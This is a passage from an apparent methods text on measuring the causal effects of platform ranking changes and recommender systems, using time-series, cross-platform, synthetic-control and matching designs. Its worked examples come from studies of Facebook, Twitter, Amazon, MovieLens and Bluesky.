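The comparison group was also exposed to a recommender system, because its members had joined the tracking service to get music recommendations based on everything they played. To isolate the effect of Spotify's recommendations, a researcher would need to study people who already had its full catalogue and then gained or lost only the recommendations.

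## Studying algorithm changes that reach every user at once

The studies of Reddit's News tab and of Spotify compared people who had a new feature with people who did not. When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, there is no such comparison group unless the platform keeps a few users on the old version. Twitter did this with a random 1 per cent of users when it introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, but outsiders rarely have access to such a group.

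Researchers outside the platform can instead compare outcomes after the change with a projection of the platform's earlier trend, the same publishers on another platform, a different kind of content on the same platform, or a combination of several comparison series. The unit of analysis is usually a publisher or a post, so these studies measure what happened to content and provide little evidence about its readers.

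### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series uses a long run of data from before the change to predict what would have happened after it. The usual regression is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Postₜ + β₃Postₜ(t − T) + εₜ

Yₜ is the outcome in week t, T is the week of the change, and Postₜ is 1 from that week on. β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend.

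Suppose a newspaper's posts get 1,000 reactions in week 0, and the number grows by 10 a week. In week 20 the platform changes its ranking and reactions drop to 900. The first 20 weeks averaged 1,095, so a before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 195. On the earlier trend, reactions would have reached 1,200 in week 20, so an interrupted time series gives a loss of 300.

The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the algorithm change and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. Platforms change so often that the second condition rarely holds. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) lists 399 changes to algorithms, features and rules that Facebook announced between 2016 and 2025, about one every eight or nine days.

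Long series also hold less information than they seem to. Talaga and colleagues found an autocorrelation of 0.985 in weekly reactions to Facebook posts, so each week closely resembled the one before. With autocorrelation φ, n weeks give roughly as much information about the average as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent weeks. For the 476 weeks in that study, this is about four. Researchers who treat the weeks as independent in a regression can easily mistake slow drift for an effect.

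Studying many algorithm changes together makes it less likely that a coinciding event explains the result. McNally and Bastos (2025), in *The news feed is not a black box*, compared engagement with about a million Guardian articles on Facebook against the dates of 52 ranking updates between 2011 and 2020. Engagement with hard news shifted roughly three weeks after an update, while engagement with soft news, such as opinion pieces, did not. One big news event could not produce a pattern across 52 updates. The three-week delay could reflect gradual rollouts, but a researcher who tries many delays is also likely to find one that looks significant by chance.

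### Twitter's algorithmic timeline

In March 2016 Twitter replaced its reverse-chronological timeline with one ranked by an algorithm. Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz studied how this affected engagement with German newspapers' tweets in *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (Jönköping University, 2024), using the same newspapers' Facebook posts as the comparison. They found that likes rose by 20 per cent and retweets by 15 per cent within 30 days of the switch.

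Comparisons between platforms usually assume parallel trends on the ratio scale, because the platforms differ much in size. Here the assumption is that likes would have grown by the same percentage on both platforms without the new timeline.

Following the same newspapers on both platforms removes most of the influence of the news, since a big story attracts attention on both. But it does not remove the influence of events that affect only one platform. Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* (2017) quotes a Twitter employee saying that the algorithm changed "on an almost daily to weekly basis". Facebook was changing too, so a 30-day window almost certainly contains smaller changes to both platforms.

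The gains were largest for newspapers and topics that were already popular, and sensationalist stories gained more than quality journalism. Regression to the mean would normally pull popular newspapers back towards the average, which works against the first result. The overall direction of the effect also agrees with the 2023 experiment on X, in which the algorithmic feed produced more engagement than the chronological one, according to Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026).

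### Facebook referrals to news sites

Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, also used Twitter as the comparison for two changes at Facebook. In December 2017 Facebook demoted engagement bait (posts that urge people to like, vote or share). At the end of January 2018 it began to favour posts from friends and family, and publishers feared they would lose much of their traffic.

Chiou and Tucker used a panel of more than 2 million US internet users to measure referrals, the visits that reach a site through a link on another site. Their regressions compare Facebook's referrals to 136 news sites with Twitter's between October 2017 and March 2018. They also tested a false start date in November, before either change. Their coefficients and standard errors imply the following changes in Facebook referrals relative to Twitter referrals.

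| | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion of engagement bait | −14% | −27% to +1% |
| Promotion of friends' posts | −4% | −19% to +14% |
| False start date in November | −20% | −39% to +6% |

(One passage of the paper gives the first drop as 24 per cent, but this is an arithmetic slip, since 1 − 0.86 = 0.14.)

In the third result, the drop at the false date is larger than the one Chiou and Tucker attribute to Facebook, although they find the result reassuring because it is not statistically significant. The gap between the platforms was evidently moving before the algorithm changed, and two earlier months are too few to show how much it normally moves. The regressions also count all of December as exposed, although Facebook made the change on the 18th.

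The second result is weak evidence that the friends-first change did no harm, since it is consistent with a loss of almost a fifth. It also compares referrals in February and March with those in December and January. If sites were recovering from the first change by then, the recovery would hide part of any new loss.

The more convincing finding is that referrals from Facebook fell by about 37 per cent relative to Twitter among the newest quarter of sites, while the older sites showed no clear fall. A general shift between the two platforms would have affected old and new sites alike. The test at the false date also did not show newer sites' Facebook referrals already falling relative to Twitter. Chiou and Tucker suggest that young sites relied more on engagement bait to build an audience.

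#### Why more sites do not help much

A study with 136 news sites may seem to have plenty of data, but it has only two platforms and one date for each change. Suppose that the gap between Facebook and Twitter referrals, in logarithms, varies from month to month by a standard deviation σ that all sites share, and that each site adds its own variation s. With n sites, one month before the change and one month after it, the standard error of the estimate is

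√(2 × (σ² + s²/n))

Adding sites shrinks only the second term. If σ is 0.10, a swing of about 10 per cent, the standard error can't fall below 0.14 however many sites there are. Chiou and Tucker's estimated effect for engagement bait is 0.149 on the same scale. They cluster their standard errors by site, which accounts for s but not σ.

Their analysis of how often people logged off from Facebook is the extreme case. It estimates nine quantities from 12 numbers, one per platform per month. The regression fits almost perfectly and gives a highly significant fall of 20 per cent, but an unrelated event on either platform could have caused the fall.

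Researchers can estimate σ better with a longer history of the gap between platforms. They can also look for parts of the data that the change should have affected more than others, such as newer sites.

### Synthetic control

A single comparison platform may be a poor match. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unexposed units, called the donor pool. Researchers choose the weights so that the average follows the exposed unit as closely as possible before the change.

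In the simplest version, researchers find the weights wⱼ that minimise

Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

over the periods t before the change, where Y₁ₜ is the exposed unit's outcome and Yⱼₜ is donor j's. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the synthetic control always lies within the range of the donors.

Suppose one platform changes its ranking after month 3. A researcher records average likes per post for the same publishers on that platform and on two others.

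| | Exposed platform | Platform A | Platform B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Month 2 | 46 | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Month 3 | 43 | 35 | 51 | 43 |
| Month 4 | 38 | 36 | 54 | 45 |

With all the weight on platform B, the squared errors for the first three months add up to 200. Moving a quarter of the weight to A reduces the total to 50. Equal weights reduce it to zero, so the average of A and B matches the exposed platform's earlier path, which neither platform does alone. This synthetic control predicts 45 likes for month 4, so the estimated effect is 38 − 45 = −7 likes.

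The match is rarely that exact. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) applies the method to posts on X that other users had corrected with a note. For each post, the researchers built a synthetic control from other posts, weighted to minimise the squared distance between the two on engagement measures recorded before the note appeared. They point out that if a gap remained between the two before the note, simply subtracting the synthetic control afterwards can bias the estimate.

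When a platform releases a change in only some countries, the other countries can serve as donors for a synthetic control. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions from a country whose users gained access to AI inside the platform with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of petitions from Australia, India and New Zealand. Petitions in the country with access became longer and more varied in vocabulary than those in the synthetic control, but did worse on the measures of success.

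To judge whether an effect is larger than chance would produce, researchers repeat the analysis as if each donor in turn had been the exposed unit, a placebo test described in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). They divide each unit's average squared error after the change by its average squared error before it, then see where the truly exposed unit ranks. With three donors there are only four units, so even the most extreme result would come up one time in four by chance. Reaching the usual 5 per cent level takes at least 19 donors.

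Researchers studying a worldwide ranking change rarely have 19 comparable platforms to use as donors. They can find more donors among pages on the same platform that publish other kinds of content, but if the change sends attention to those pages, the comparison will be biased whatever weights they choose.

### Facebook's demotion of news

Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would test showing people less news and political content. It widened the tests, confirmed in July 2022 that it had applied the change globally, strengthened it in April 2023, and reversed it in January 2025.

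Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts by 40 US news outlets and 396,468 posts by 21 other pages, including those of the National Football League, Netflix and Walmart, from January 2016 to February 2025. They measured reactions, which are likes and similar one-click responses. Because a company's announcements may not match the dates of its software changes, they used a program to find points where the level or trend of reactions to news shifted. It found 11, which divide the data into 12 periods. They used regression to estimate the average reactions per post in each period, with adjustments to keep the largest outlets from dominating.

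| Period | News, reactions per post | Non-news, reactions per post | News as a share of non-news |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,395 | 4,438 | 54% |
| March to July 2021 | 1,966 | 3,949 | 50% |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,783 | 4,272 | 42% |
| April to October 2022 | 1,180 | 6,385 | 18% |
| October 2022 to July 2023 | 835 | 5,477 | 15% |
| July 2023 to March 2024 | 517 | 7,879 | 7% |
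| March to December 2024 | 649 | 7,691 | 8% |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,200 | 8,153 | 15% |

Between the first period and the lowest point in 2023–24, reactions to news fell by 78 per cent, and reactions to non-news pages happened to rise by the same percentage. The starting point Talaga and colleagues chose was a peak, because the pandemic and a presidential election had raised interest in news in 2020. This makes little difference to the result, since reactions to news still fell by 76 per cent when measured against the average of all the periods before the demotion.

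Their difference-in-differences estimates compare each period with the one before. Two are statistically significant. News reactions were 0.44 times what the non-news trend predicted in April to October 2022 (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.90) and 0.43 times in July 2023 to March 2024 (0.21 to 0.88). The earlier news and non-news trends did not differ significantly (p = 0.42), but that test covers only four changes between periods, and the individual estimates are very imprecise. In those years, changes in news reactions relative to non-news reactions ranged from a fall of 28 per cent to a rise of 43 per cent. The later drops of 56 and 57 per cent were larger than any of these changes.

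The evidence linking these drops to particular decisions at Facebook is weaker. Talaga and colleagues looked for announcements within a month or two of each shift, but announcements came about every eight or nine days, so almost any date has several nearby. The program also picked the dividing points because reactions shifted there, which makes the differences between neighbouring periods look more significant than they are. Talaga and colleagues accept that they cannot tie an effect to a single change, and interpret each estimate as the combined effect of everything Facebook did around that time.

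#### Rival explanations

Talaga and colleagues also checked whether something other than the algorithm could have reduced reactions to news. The number of Facebook users in the US kept growing, and the share of Americans who use Facebook for news rose from 28 to 32 per cent after 2021. The outlets kept posting at a fairly steady rate. Surveys showed that interest in news fell by 7 to 10 per cent, far less than reactions did. Facebook sent fewer visitors to news publishers, while other social media sent fairly stable numbers. Total visits to some of the outlets' websites held fairly steady.

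These checks make it unlikely that a loss of interest in news explains the whole fall. Reactions to news also rose by 85 per cent from the previous period when Facebook reversed its policy, which suggests that the policy contributed to the fall. But this rise coincided with Donald Trump's return to office, and relative to non-news pages it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance (a factor of 1.74, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.66).

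#### A contaminated comparison

Combining the two changes gives a much larger effect than the fall in reactions to news alone:

0.22 / 1.78 = 0.12

Talaga and colleagues estimate the total causal effect as a fall of 88 per cent, with an interval from 78 to 93. This estimate depends on the non-news pages being unaffected by the demotion.

The change may also have affected the other posts used for comparison. A feed has limited space, so when Facebook removes news it must show something else. Suppose a feed has 100 places, 50 for news and 50 for other posts, and the platform gives 25 of the news places to other posts. News loses 50 per cent of its places and other posts gain 50 per cent, so difference-in-differences on the ratio scale gives 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, a fall of 67 per cent. This overstates the loss because it counts the same 25 places twice, once as a loss to news and once as growth that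 news missed. The effect on other posts is a spillover, an effect of one unit's exposure on another's outcome.

Let g be the factor by which reactions to news would have changed without the demotion. The proportion lost is then

1 − 0.22/g

Reactions to news fell by 78 per cent, and this is the effect of the demotion if they would otherwise have stayed at their 2020–21 level (g = 1). Relative to the other pages, the fall was 88 per cent. That is the effect only if reactions to news would have grown by 78 per cent, as reactions to the other pages did (g = 1.78), which requires that none of the non-news growth came from the space news had left. If half of that growth would have happened anyway and news would have shared in it, the effect is 84 per cent. If reactions to news would have fallen by 10 per cent, in line with the surveys, it is 76 per cent.

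Going by the published totals, displacement could easily explain the growth. Multiplying posts by average reactions gives about 900 million fewer reactions for the 40 news outlets in 2023 than in 2020, and about 50 million more for the 21 other pages. The gain is only 6 per cent of the loss. But the other pages may also have grown for unrelated reasons. Seven belong to sports organisations, and one belongs to Peacock, a streaming service that launched only in 2020. Reactions to the other pages did not fall when news returned to the feed in early 2025, although simple displacement predicts that they would. That estimate is very imprecise.

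Following the same 21 pages on another platform would help separate these explanations. If the football league's posts had gained just as much there, the demotion of news would probably explain little of its growth on Facebook. Researchers could also use comparison content that people do not see in the same feed.

The choice between 78 and 88 per cent hardly affects the conclusion that Facebook greatly reduced reactions to news, but it matters more for smaller changes. In the 2022 estimate of a 56 per cent drop, reactions to news fell by 34 per cent, and the rest of the estimated drop came from a 49 per cent rise in reactions to the other pages.

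Comparing news outlets with each other avoids the problem of the non-news pages, but it can show only whether some outlets lost more than others. Reactions fell by 86 per cent for outlets in the lowest third of expert quality ratings, 65 per cent for the middle third and 79 per cent for the top third.

### Reactions as a measure of visibility

The demotion was meant to change what people saw, but Talaga and colleagues had view counts for only some of the posts, so they used reactions as a stand-in for visibility. For posts with both counts, the correlation between views and reactions was 0.79.

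That correlation shows that posts with more views tend to get more reactions. It does not show that views and reactions change by the same percentage over time, because

reactions = views × reactions per view

If reactions fall to 22 per cent of their earlier level, views could have fallen to 22 per cent with reactions per view unchanged, or views could have fallen to 40 per cent and reactions per view to 55 per cent. Ranking can affect both. For example, if Facebook stops showing news to people who rarely care about it, the remaining viewers may react more often.

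Changes in people's behaviour can also reduce engagement. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built a simulation with separate settings for what users see and how they respond. Switching to a chronological feed reduced engagement, but so did warning users about misinformation in advance and prompting them to think about accuracy. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a drop in reactions alone whether what users see or how they respond has changed.

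In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) used Meta's own view counts to compare the three weeks before the company's announcement of 19 July 2022 with the three weeks after it. Average views per news post fell by about 27 per cent, while engagement per view fell by less than 3 per cent, which is well within chance variation. Engagement was therefore a good guide to views over those six weeks. It is less certain that this remained true until 2024, since users had time to change their habits.

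### Publishers that adapt

Publishers also respond to the algorithm. Shen matched online and print headlines for the same stories in 11 US newspapers and scored their political slant by how often they used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Online headlines were generally more slanted than print ones. Because the announcement concerned political content, Shen treated stories with more slanted print headlines as more exposed to it, then compared how the gap between online and print slant changed for more and less exposed stories.

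Before the announcement, the difference between the online and print headlines was 0.71 points larger for each extra point of print slant. In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41 points. The drop was similar when measured over two weeks and somewhat smaller over four. Shen found no effect at false announcement dates, and neither the emotional tone of headlines nor the number of posts changed detectably. Shen concludes that newspapers had been adding slant to get more views from the algorithm, and added less once they expected it to bring fewer views.

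The finding complicates any estimate based on reactions. If slanted headlines attract reactions, part of the fall in reactions after July 2022 came from newspapers writing milder headlines. An estimate of the total effect of Facebook's decision should include that part, but an estimate of how the ranking change alone affected an unchanged post should not.

Adaptation can also make an effect fade. Chiou and Tucker report that sites skilled at attracting search traffic regained their Facebook referrals by January 2018, while less skilled sites did not. They estimated the two groups separately and did not test the difference between them. They also measured the recovery from December, when the change had been in force for only two weeks.

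When a study compares two platforms, publishers can respond to a change on one by altering their posts on both. If the German newspapers had written catchier posts for Twitter's new timeline and reused them on Facebook, engagement would have risen on both platforms, and the comparison would have understated the full effect. Researchers can check for this with public data by looking at whether the text of the posts changed on either platform.

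## Comparing recommended and unrecommended items

The studies of Twitter and Facebook followed content before and after a change in ranking. Researchers can also study a recommender that stays the same, by comparing the items it recommends with similar items it leaves out, to estimate how much extra viewing or buying the recommendations cause.

### Correlated demand

People who want one product often want the products recommended beside it, a pattern called correlated demand. In the example of the gloves and the hat, Sharma and colleagues call the click on the hat a convenience click if the shopper would have searched for one anyway. A causal click takes someone to a page they would not otherwise have visited. Counting clicks adds the two together:

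clicks on recommendations = causal clicks + convenience clicks

Recommendations can also make demand more correlated. Kumar and Hosanagar (2018), in *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand*, describe a US fashion retailer whose recommendation software scored each pair of products partly by how often people had viewed or bought both in the previous 30 days. Popular pairs therefore got recommended, which made them more popular.

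Counting clicks or purchases can favour an algorithm whose recommendations have a smaller effect. Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, compared algorithms on simulated shopping data that include what each user would buy with and without a recommendation. Users bought 18.7 per cent of the items a conventional algorithm recommended but would have bought 15.7 per cent of them anyway, so the effect was 3.0 percentage points. Another algorithm, designed to find items people would not otherwise buy, had a lower purchase rate of 13.6 per cent but a larger effect of 5.1 points.

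### Sudden jumps in traffic

To separate causal clicks from convenience clicks on Amazon, Sharma and colleagues used the logs of 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. The logs cover 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products between September 2013 and May 2014. A code in each Amazon web address showed how the visitor had reached the page, so the researchers could tell clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from a search. Clicks on recommendations accounted for more than half of page views for shoes and clothing, compared with about 30 per cent overall.

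The researchers then looked for days when a product's traffic suddenly jumped. Visits had to come from at least ten people and be at least five times as high as the product's median, the previous day's figure and the previous week's average. They found 4,774 such jumps across 4,126 products.

Demand for a product and for the items recommended beside it can still be correlated during a jump. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show in January 2013 to promote a new book, viewers may also have become curious about his older books, which Amazon listed beside it, and some would have searched for them without the recommendations. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the 4,314 jumps during which direct visits to the recommended products stayed roughly flat.

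Their estimate of the causal click-through rate is

ρ = extra clicks on the recommendation / extra visits to the product

Suppose a celebrity wears a pair of gloves and brings a crowd to their page, where Amazon recommends a hat.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the jump | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the gloves | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| Clicks from the gloves to the hat | 12 | 27 | 15 |
| Direct visits to the hat | 40 | 40 | 0 |

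The causal rate is 15/500 = 3 per cent. Since direct visits to the hat did not change, demand for it probably didn't either, so the 15 extra clicks came from people who would not have looked for it. On an ordinary day with 100 visitors, the recommendation therefore causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks. At least nine, or 75 per cent, would have happened anyway. The 3 clicks are an upper limit because the calculation treats all 100 visitors as open to influence, although some of them already wanted a hat.

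The numbers in the example are similar to the study's results. The causal rate was about 3 per cent, and at least 75 per cent of page views from clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. If the same share applies to all of Amazon's recommendations, they cause about 8 per cent of page views, not 30 per cent. Belluf and colleagues' experiment on the Latin American shopping site found a similar effect of 5 to 9 per cent.

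#### What the estimate assumes

The method uses direct visits as a stand-in for demand, and it counts direct visits to the recommended product as "flat" even if they vary by up to 30 per cent of the size of the jump. In the example, that is 150 visits, ten times the number of extra clicks. Some of the extra clicks could therefore have come from people who already wanted a hat. If so, the estimated causal rate would be too high, and the true share of causal clicks would be even smaller than a quarter.

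A stricter limit would create a different error, pushing the estimated rate down by favouring recommended products that get few direct visits and may be less interesting. But the choice of limit seems to matter little, because even the loosest one gave a causal rate of about 4 per cent.

The more serious risk is that people who arrive during a jump behave differently from ordinary visitors. Economists call an outside push like this an instrumental variable, and it measures the effect only on the people it brings in. If the crowd came for one pair of gloves and left, its members would click on fewer recommendations than ordinary visitors do. If ordinary visitors had a causal rate of 6 per cent, the recommendation would cause up to 6 of the 12 clicks, and as few as half would have happened anyway.

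Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this. They checked the price history of 30 products and found no noticeable discounts on the days of the jumps. Leaving out the holiday season, or visits from websites that advertise deals, barely changed the results. But visitors during jumps were more interested than usual in the product's category. "At least 75 per cent" is therefore less certain than it sounds, although click counts probably still overstate the effect of recommendations by a large margin.

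The result applies mainly to popular products, with e-books over-represented, and to one kind of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought". It concerns page views, because the logs did not identify purchases. It also describes what would happen if Amazon removed the recommendations from one page. Sharma and colleagues expect removing them from the whole site to have a smaller effect than their estimate implies, because shoppers would learn to search more.

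### The split-door method

Most products never have a sudden jump in traffic. A follow-up study, *Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016), showed how to use ordinary variation as well. If daily visits to the gloves vary independently of direct visits to the hat, then whatever drives interest in the gloves is probably not driving interest in the hat. The name refers to splitting visits to the hat into those that come through the recommendation and those that come directly.

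The method has three steps:

1. Divide the records for each pair of products into 15-day periods.
2. In each period, test whether daily visits to the first product are independent of daily direct visits to the recommended one.
3. Keep the periods that pass, and treat the click-through rate in them as causal.

The second step reverses the usual logic of a significance test, because the researchers want evidence that the two series are unrelated. They kept a period only if the two series were less closely related than at least 95 per cent of series generated at random. Even truly independent products meet this standard only about one time in 20.

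Of more than 114,000 candidate periods, over 7,000 passed. Their click-through rate was 2.6 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent across all pairs of products. The periods that passed may have come from products with fewer clicks to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the two rates for the same products. Among these products, the ordinary click-through rate ranged from 5 per cent for personal computers to 14 per cent for e-books, while the causal rate was below 5 per cent in every category. Sharma and colleagues conclude that, depending on the category, 50 to 80 per cent of the traffic credited to recommendations would have happened anyway.

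The crucial assumption, which Sharma and colleagues call connectedness, is that anything that makes people click on the recommended hat also leads some people to visit it directly. It would fail if everyone who wanted both products used the recommendation because it was there, since direct visits would then not reflect correlated demand. They think some people would probably still go to the product directly, but with only 15 days in each period, the test could easily miss a small rise in direct visits.

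The third step has a related weakness. Suppose nine people a day come for gloves and always want a hat too, however much total traffic varies. Direct visits to the hat would look independent of visits to the gloves, and the method would count all nine clicks as causal. Both errors make the estimated causal rate too high, so they do not undermine the conclusion that click counts overstate the effect.

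The split-door method improves on the earlier method mostly by covering more products. It found usable periods for more than 5,000 products, compared with about 4,000 that had suitable jumps. Relaxing the test to 80 per cent raised the number to about 11,000, but roughly one in five of the periods would then probably be invalid. The products that passed the stricter test were spread across categories in almost the same proportions as all the products examined. However, the researchers examined only about 22,000 of the 1.3 million products, those with at least ten visits on some day. The results therefore provide little evidence about obscure products, for which recommendations may matter more because few people would search for them.

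### Similar products without a recommendation

A different approach is to find products that could plausibly have been recommended but were not. Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan (2012), in *The Visible Hand?*, studied more than 250,000 books on Amazon, each with links to books that the same customers had bought. They wanted to know whether a visible link made demand for two books move together more closely than it otherwise would. They built three comparison sets for each book:

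- books that Amazon did not yet link to it but would within days
- books linked to it on the website of a rival seller, Barnes & Noble, which Amazon's customers would not see on Amazon
- all the other books, weighted by the estimated probability of a link, which works like a propensity score

The visible link made the influence of related books on each other's demand up to three times as strong.

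How much of the threefold difference is due to the link depends on how alike the books are. Amazon adds a link once enough customers buy two books together, so a pair that will be linked next week is probably bought together less often today than a pair that is already linked. Correlated demand could therefore explain some of the difference. Barnes & Noble's links avoid this timing problem, but they reflect the tastes of different customers. Sharma and colleagues note that the result depends critically on the sets being similar, which is hard to verify. The researchers also estimated demand from Amazon's sales ranks, and a threefold change in how demand moves together cannot be converted into a number of extra sales.

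Kumar and Hosanagar avoided the problem by randomly choosing which of the fashion retailer's visitors saw recommendations on product pages. The recommendations were all for substitutes, such as other women's tops. They raised daily page views per product by 7.5 per cent, close to the 8 per cent that Sharma and colleagues estimated for Amazon.

The experiment also found that recommending substitutes beside a product a visitor was viewing reduced that product's sales by 1.9 per cent and raised sales of the substitutes by 9 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the substitutes would miss this loss and count some purchases that had merely moved from one product to another. The combined sales of a product and its recommended substitutes still rose by 11 per cent.

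### Matching on the platform's selection rule

Researchers who know how a platform chooses its recommendations can build a better comparison. Sato explains that whoever designs the selection knows all of its inputs, and that confounders can influence who gets the recommendation only through those inputs. Comparing only cases with the same inputs therefore removes all confounding, including from traits that nobody recorded.

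Suppose a platform uses suppliers' locations, products and past bids to choose which of them to alert about a new contract. Suppliers that are short of work will bid more eagerly, but the algorithm has no data on their order books. Being short of work can affect the selection only through the inputs, for instance by leading a supplier to bid more often. Among suppliers with the same inputs, those that are short of work are no more likely to get an alert, so this difference cannot bias a comparison between alerted and unalerted suppliers.

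The only remaining condition is then overlap, which means the platform must sometimes alert one supplier and not another with the same inputs. If it alerts every supplier above a certain score and none below it, suppliers with identical inputs are always treated alike, so no alerted supplier has an unalerted match.

#### Recommendations to construction suppliers

*Supplier Responses to Platform Recommendations in Business-to-Business Electronic Commerce* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a Chinese marketplace for the construction industry. Buyers post requests for goods such as steel, and suppliers bid for the contracts. In April 2020 the platform began to recommend requests to suppliers by text message. Its algorithm uses each supplier's profile and recent activity, and how well the supplier's products and service area fit the request.

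For each message, Chen and colleagues looked for similar suppliers that did not receive it. They first kept only suppliers with the same recommendation history as the recipient over the previous four weeks, because earlier messages could affect both later messages and later bids. They then narrowed these to suppliers with similar products and service areas, matched them on the other inputs with coarsened exact matching, and chose up to five with the closest propensity scores.

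Suppliers who received a message were 1.4 percentage points more likely to bid on the recommended request within three days (1.5 in the abstract). Chen and colleagues describe this as a 121 per cent rise on a baseline of 1.24 per cent. That baseline is the chance of bidding on any request on a given day, whereas the effect concerns one particular request over three days, so the 121 per cent figure is not very meaningful and the effect in percentage points is easier to interpret.

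The comparison is sound if chance decided which supplier in a matched set the platform alerted. But Chen and colleagues estimated the probability of an alert themselves instead of using the platform's scores, and they grouped some inputs into categories. Staff also chose a small share of the recipients by hand. The alerted supplier may therefore have had a slightly higher score than the others in its set. The platform trained its models on past bidding, so a supplier with a higher score was probably more likely to bid even without an alert, which would make the estimated effect too high.

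Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences would have to be more than four times as influential as the recorded ones to explain away the effect. The estimate did not change when they controlled for how well the supplier fitted the request. These results make it unlikely that bias explains the whole effect, but it could explain part of it. With the platform's scores, researchers could compare suppliers just above and just below the cut-off for a message.

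Good matches were also scarce. The first step left 280,759 messages with at least one comparison supplier, and the last left 25,795, about 9 per cent of them. The result applies to suppliers with close counterparts, and the effect on unusual ones could be different.

### Identical posts in Bluesky feeds

Matching controls for content most fully when the items are identical. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, used the fact that different Bluesky accounts often publish the same text, such as a news headline or a greeting. From February to April 2026 they recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 custom feeds about every ten minutes. They then grouped posts with identical text that different authors had published within two hours of each other, which produced 64,853 matched sets in 250 feeds.

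In 33 per cent of the sets, the feed listed one copy and left out another. Wang and Singhal scored each listed copy by 1/r, where r is its rank, and gave missing copies 0. Copies by new authors, meaning those whose posts the feed had not listed before as far as the records showed, scored 0.061 lower, roughly the difference between tenth place and twenty-sixth. Even when the new author had more followers than the other author, the new author's copy scored lower in 74 per cent of comparisons.

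Since the copies have the same text, differences in wording cannot explain the gap. Wang and Singhal compare the gap to the feedback loops on large platforms, in which popular accounts get more visibility and so become more popular. A simpler explanation is that some feeds accept posts only from chosen accounts, as Bluesky's News feed and Blacksky do. An author outside the list would always count as "new" in such a feed and never appear in it. The researchers checked only that both copies existed in time to be listed, not that the feed's rules allowed both authors. Repeating the analysis with only authors the feed had listed at some point would help separate the two explanations.

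The study measures how feeds rank posts, and it has no data on how rank affects readers. Wang and Singhal call their outcome "exposure", but a post near the top of a feed that nobody opens reaches no one. Comparing the likes on the two copies would not isolate the effect of rank, because public records do not show whether a like came through the feed, and the copies have different authors. An author whose posts often appear in the feed may also have more loyal followers, who would like the post wherever they saw it.

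### An experiment with equally recommendable films

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films based on users' ratings. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment there that achieves what the matched studies try to imitate. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into blocks of three with neighbouring ranks. Within each block, they randomly assigned one film to each of three groups:

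- Control: the site neither recommended the film nor asked about it.
- Exposure only: a survey could show the film's title and poster and ask how much the user expected to like it.
- Recommended: the film could appear among the site's eight "top picks", as well as in the survey.

The films in a block were almost equally recommendable to that user, so the viewing rate for the control films shows how often people would have watched the recommended ones without the recommendation. The experiment ran for six months, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. The table gives the results for blocks in which at least one film appeared in the survey or the top picks.

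| | Share of films watched | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | +0.2 points |
| Recommended | 3.2% | +2.0 points |

Crediting the recommender with every recommended film that users watched would give 3.2 per cent, but the effect was 2.0 percentage points, so about 38 per cent of that viewing would have happened anyway. The share for clicks on Amazon was much higher, at least 75 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. Clicking on a product takes far less time than watching a film, and people come to MovieLens specifically to find films they haven't thought of.

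Bringing a film to people's attention, as in the exposure-only group, had little effect, while recommending it had a much larger one. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations mainly inform people about whether they will like a film. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the paper, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) add that this matters most for less experienced users. But a survey question is a weaker form of contact than a place among the top picks, where users can click through to a trailer and a synopsis. Recommended films were 4.5 points more likely than control films to have their details page visited, so some of the larger effect may come from convenience.

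The participants were keen film-watchers who had already rated between 100 and 3,000 films, and the researchers relied on their own reports of what they watched. The design can also overstate the total effect because each user had films in all three groups. If someone watched a recommended film instead of a control film, the switch would count twice. The same problem can affect the comparison of news with other posts on Facebook.

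## Testing a design before believing it

The MovieLens researchers could rely on random assignment to make the recommended and control films alike. Researchers without an experiment need evidence that their groups would have behaved alike without the exposure. No check can prove this, but several can show that a design has failed. The checks work best in a set order, starting before anyone looks at the outcomes.

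### Writing a protocol

Researchers should begin by describing the experiment they would run if they could, and then copy each part of it as closely as the records allow. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. For the effect of Bluesky's News feed on mood, the protocol might look like this:

| | Ideal experiment | Closest copy using Bluesky records |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | People who have posted for at least 30 days and have not used the feed | The same, using only records from before the start date |
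| What the groups do | One group adds the News feed and the other does not | One group starts engaging with the feed and the other has not yet done so |
| Who goes in which group | Chance decides | Users decide, and researchers match them on earlier behaviour |
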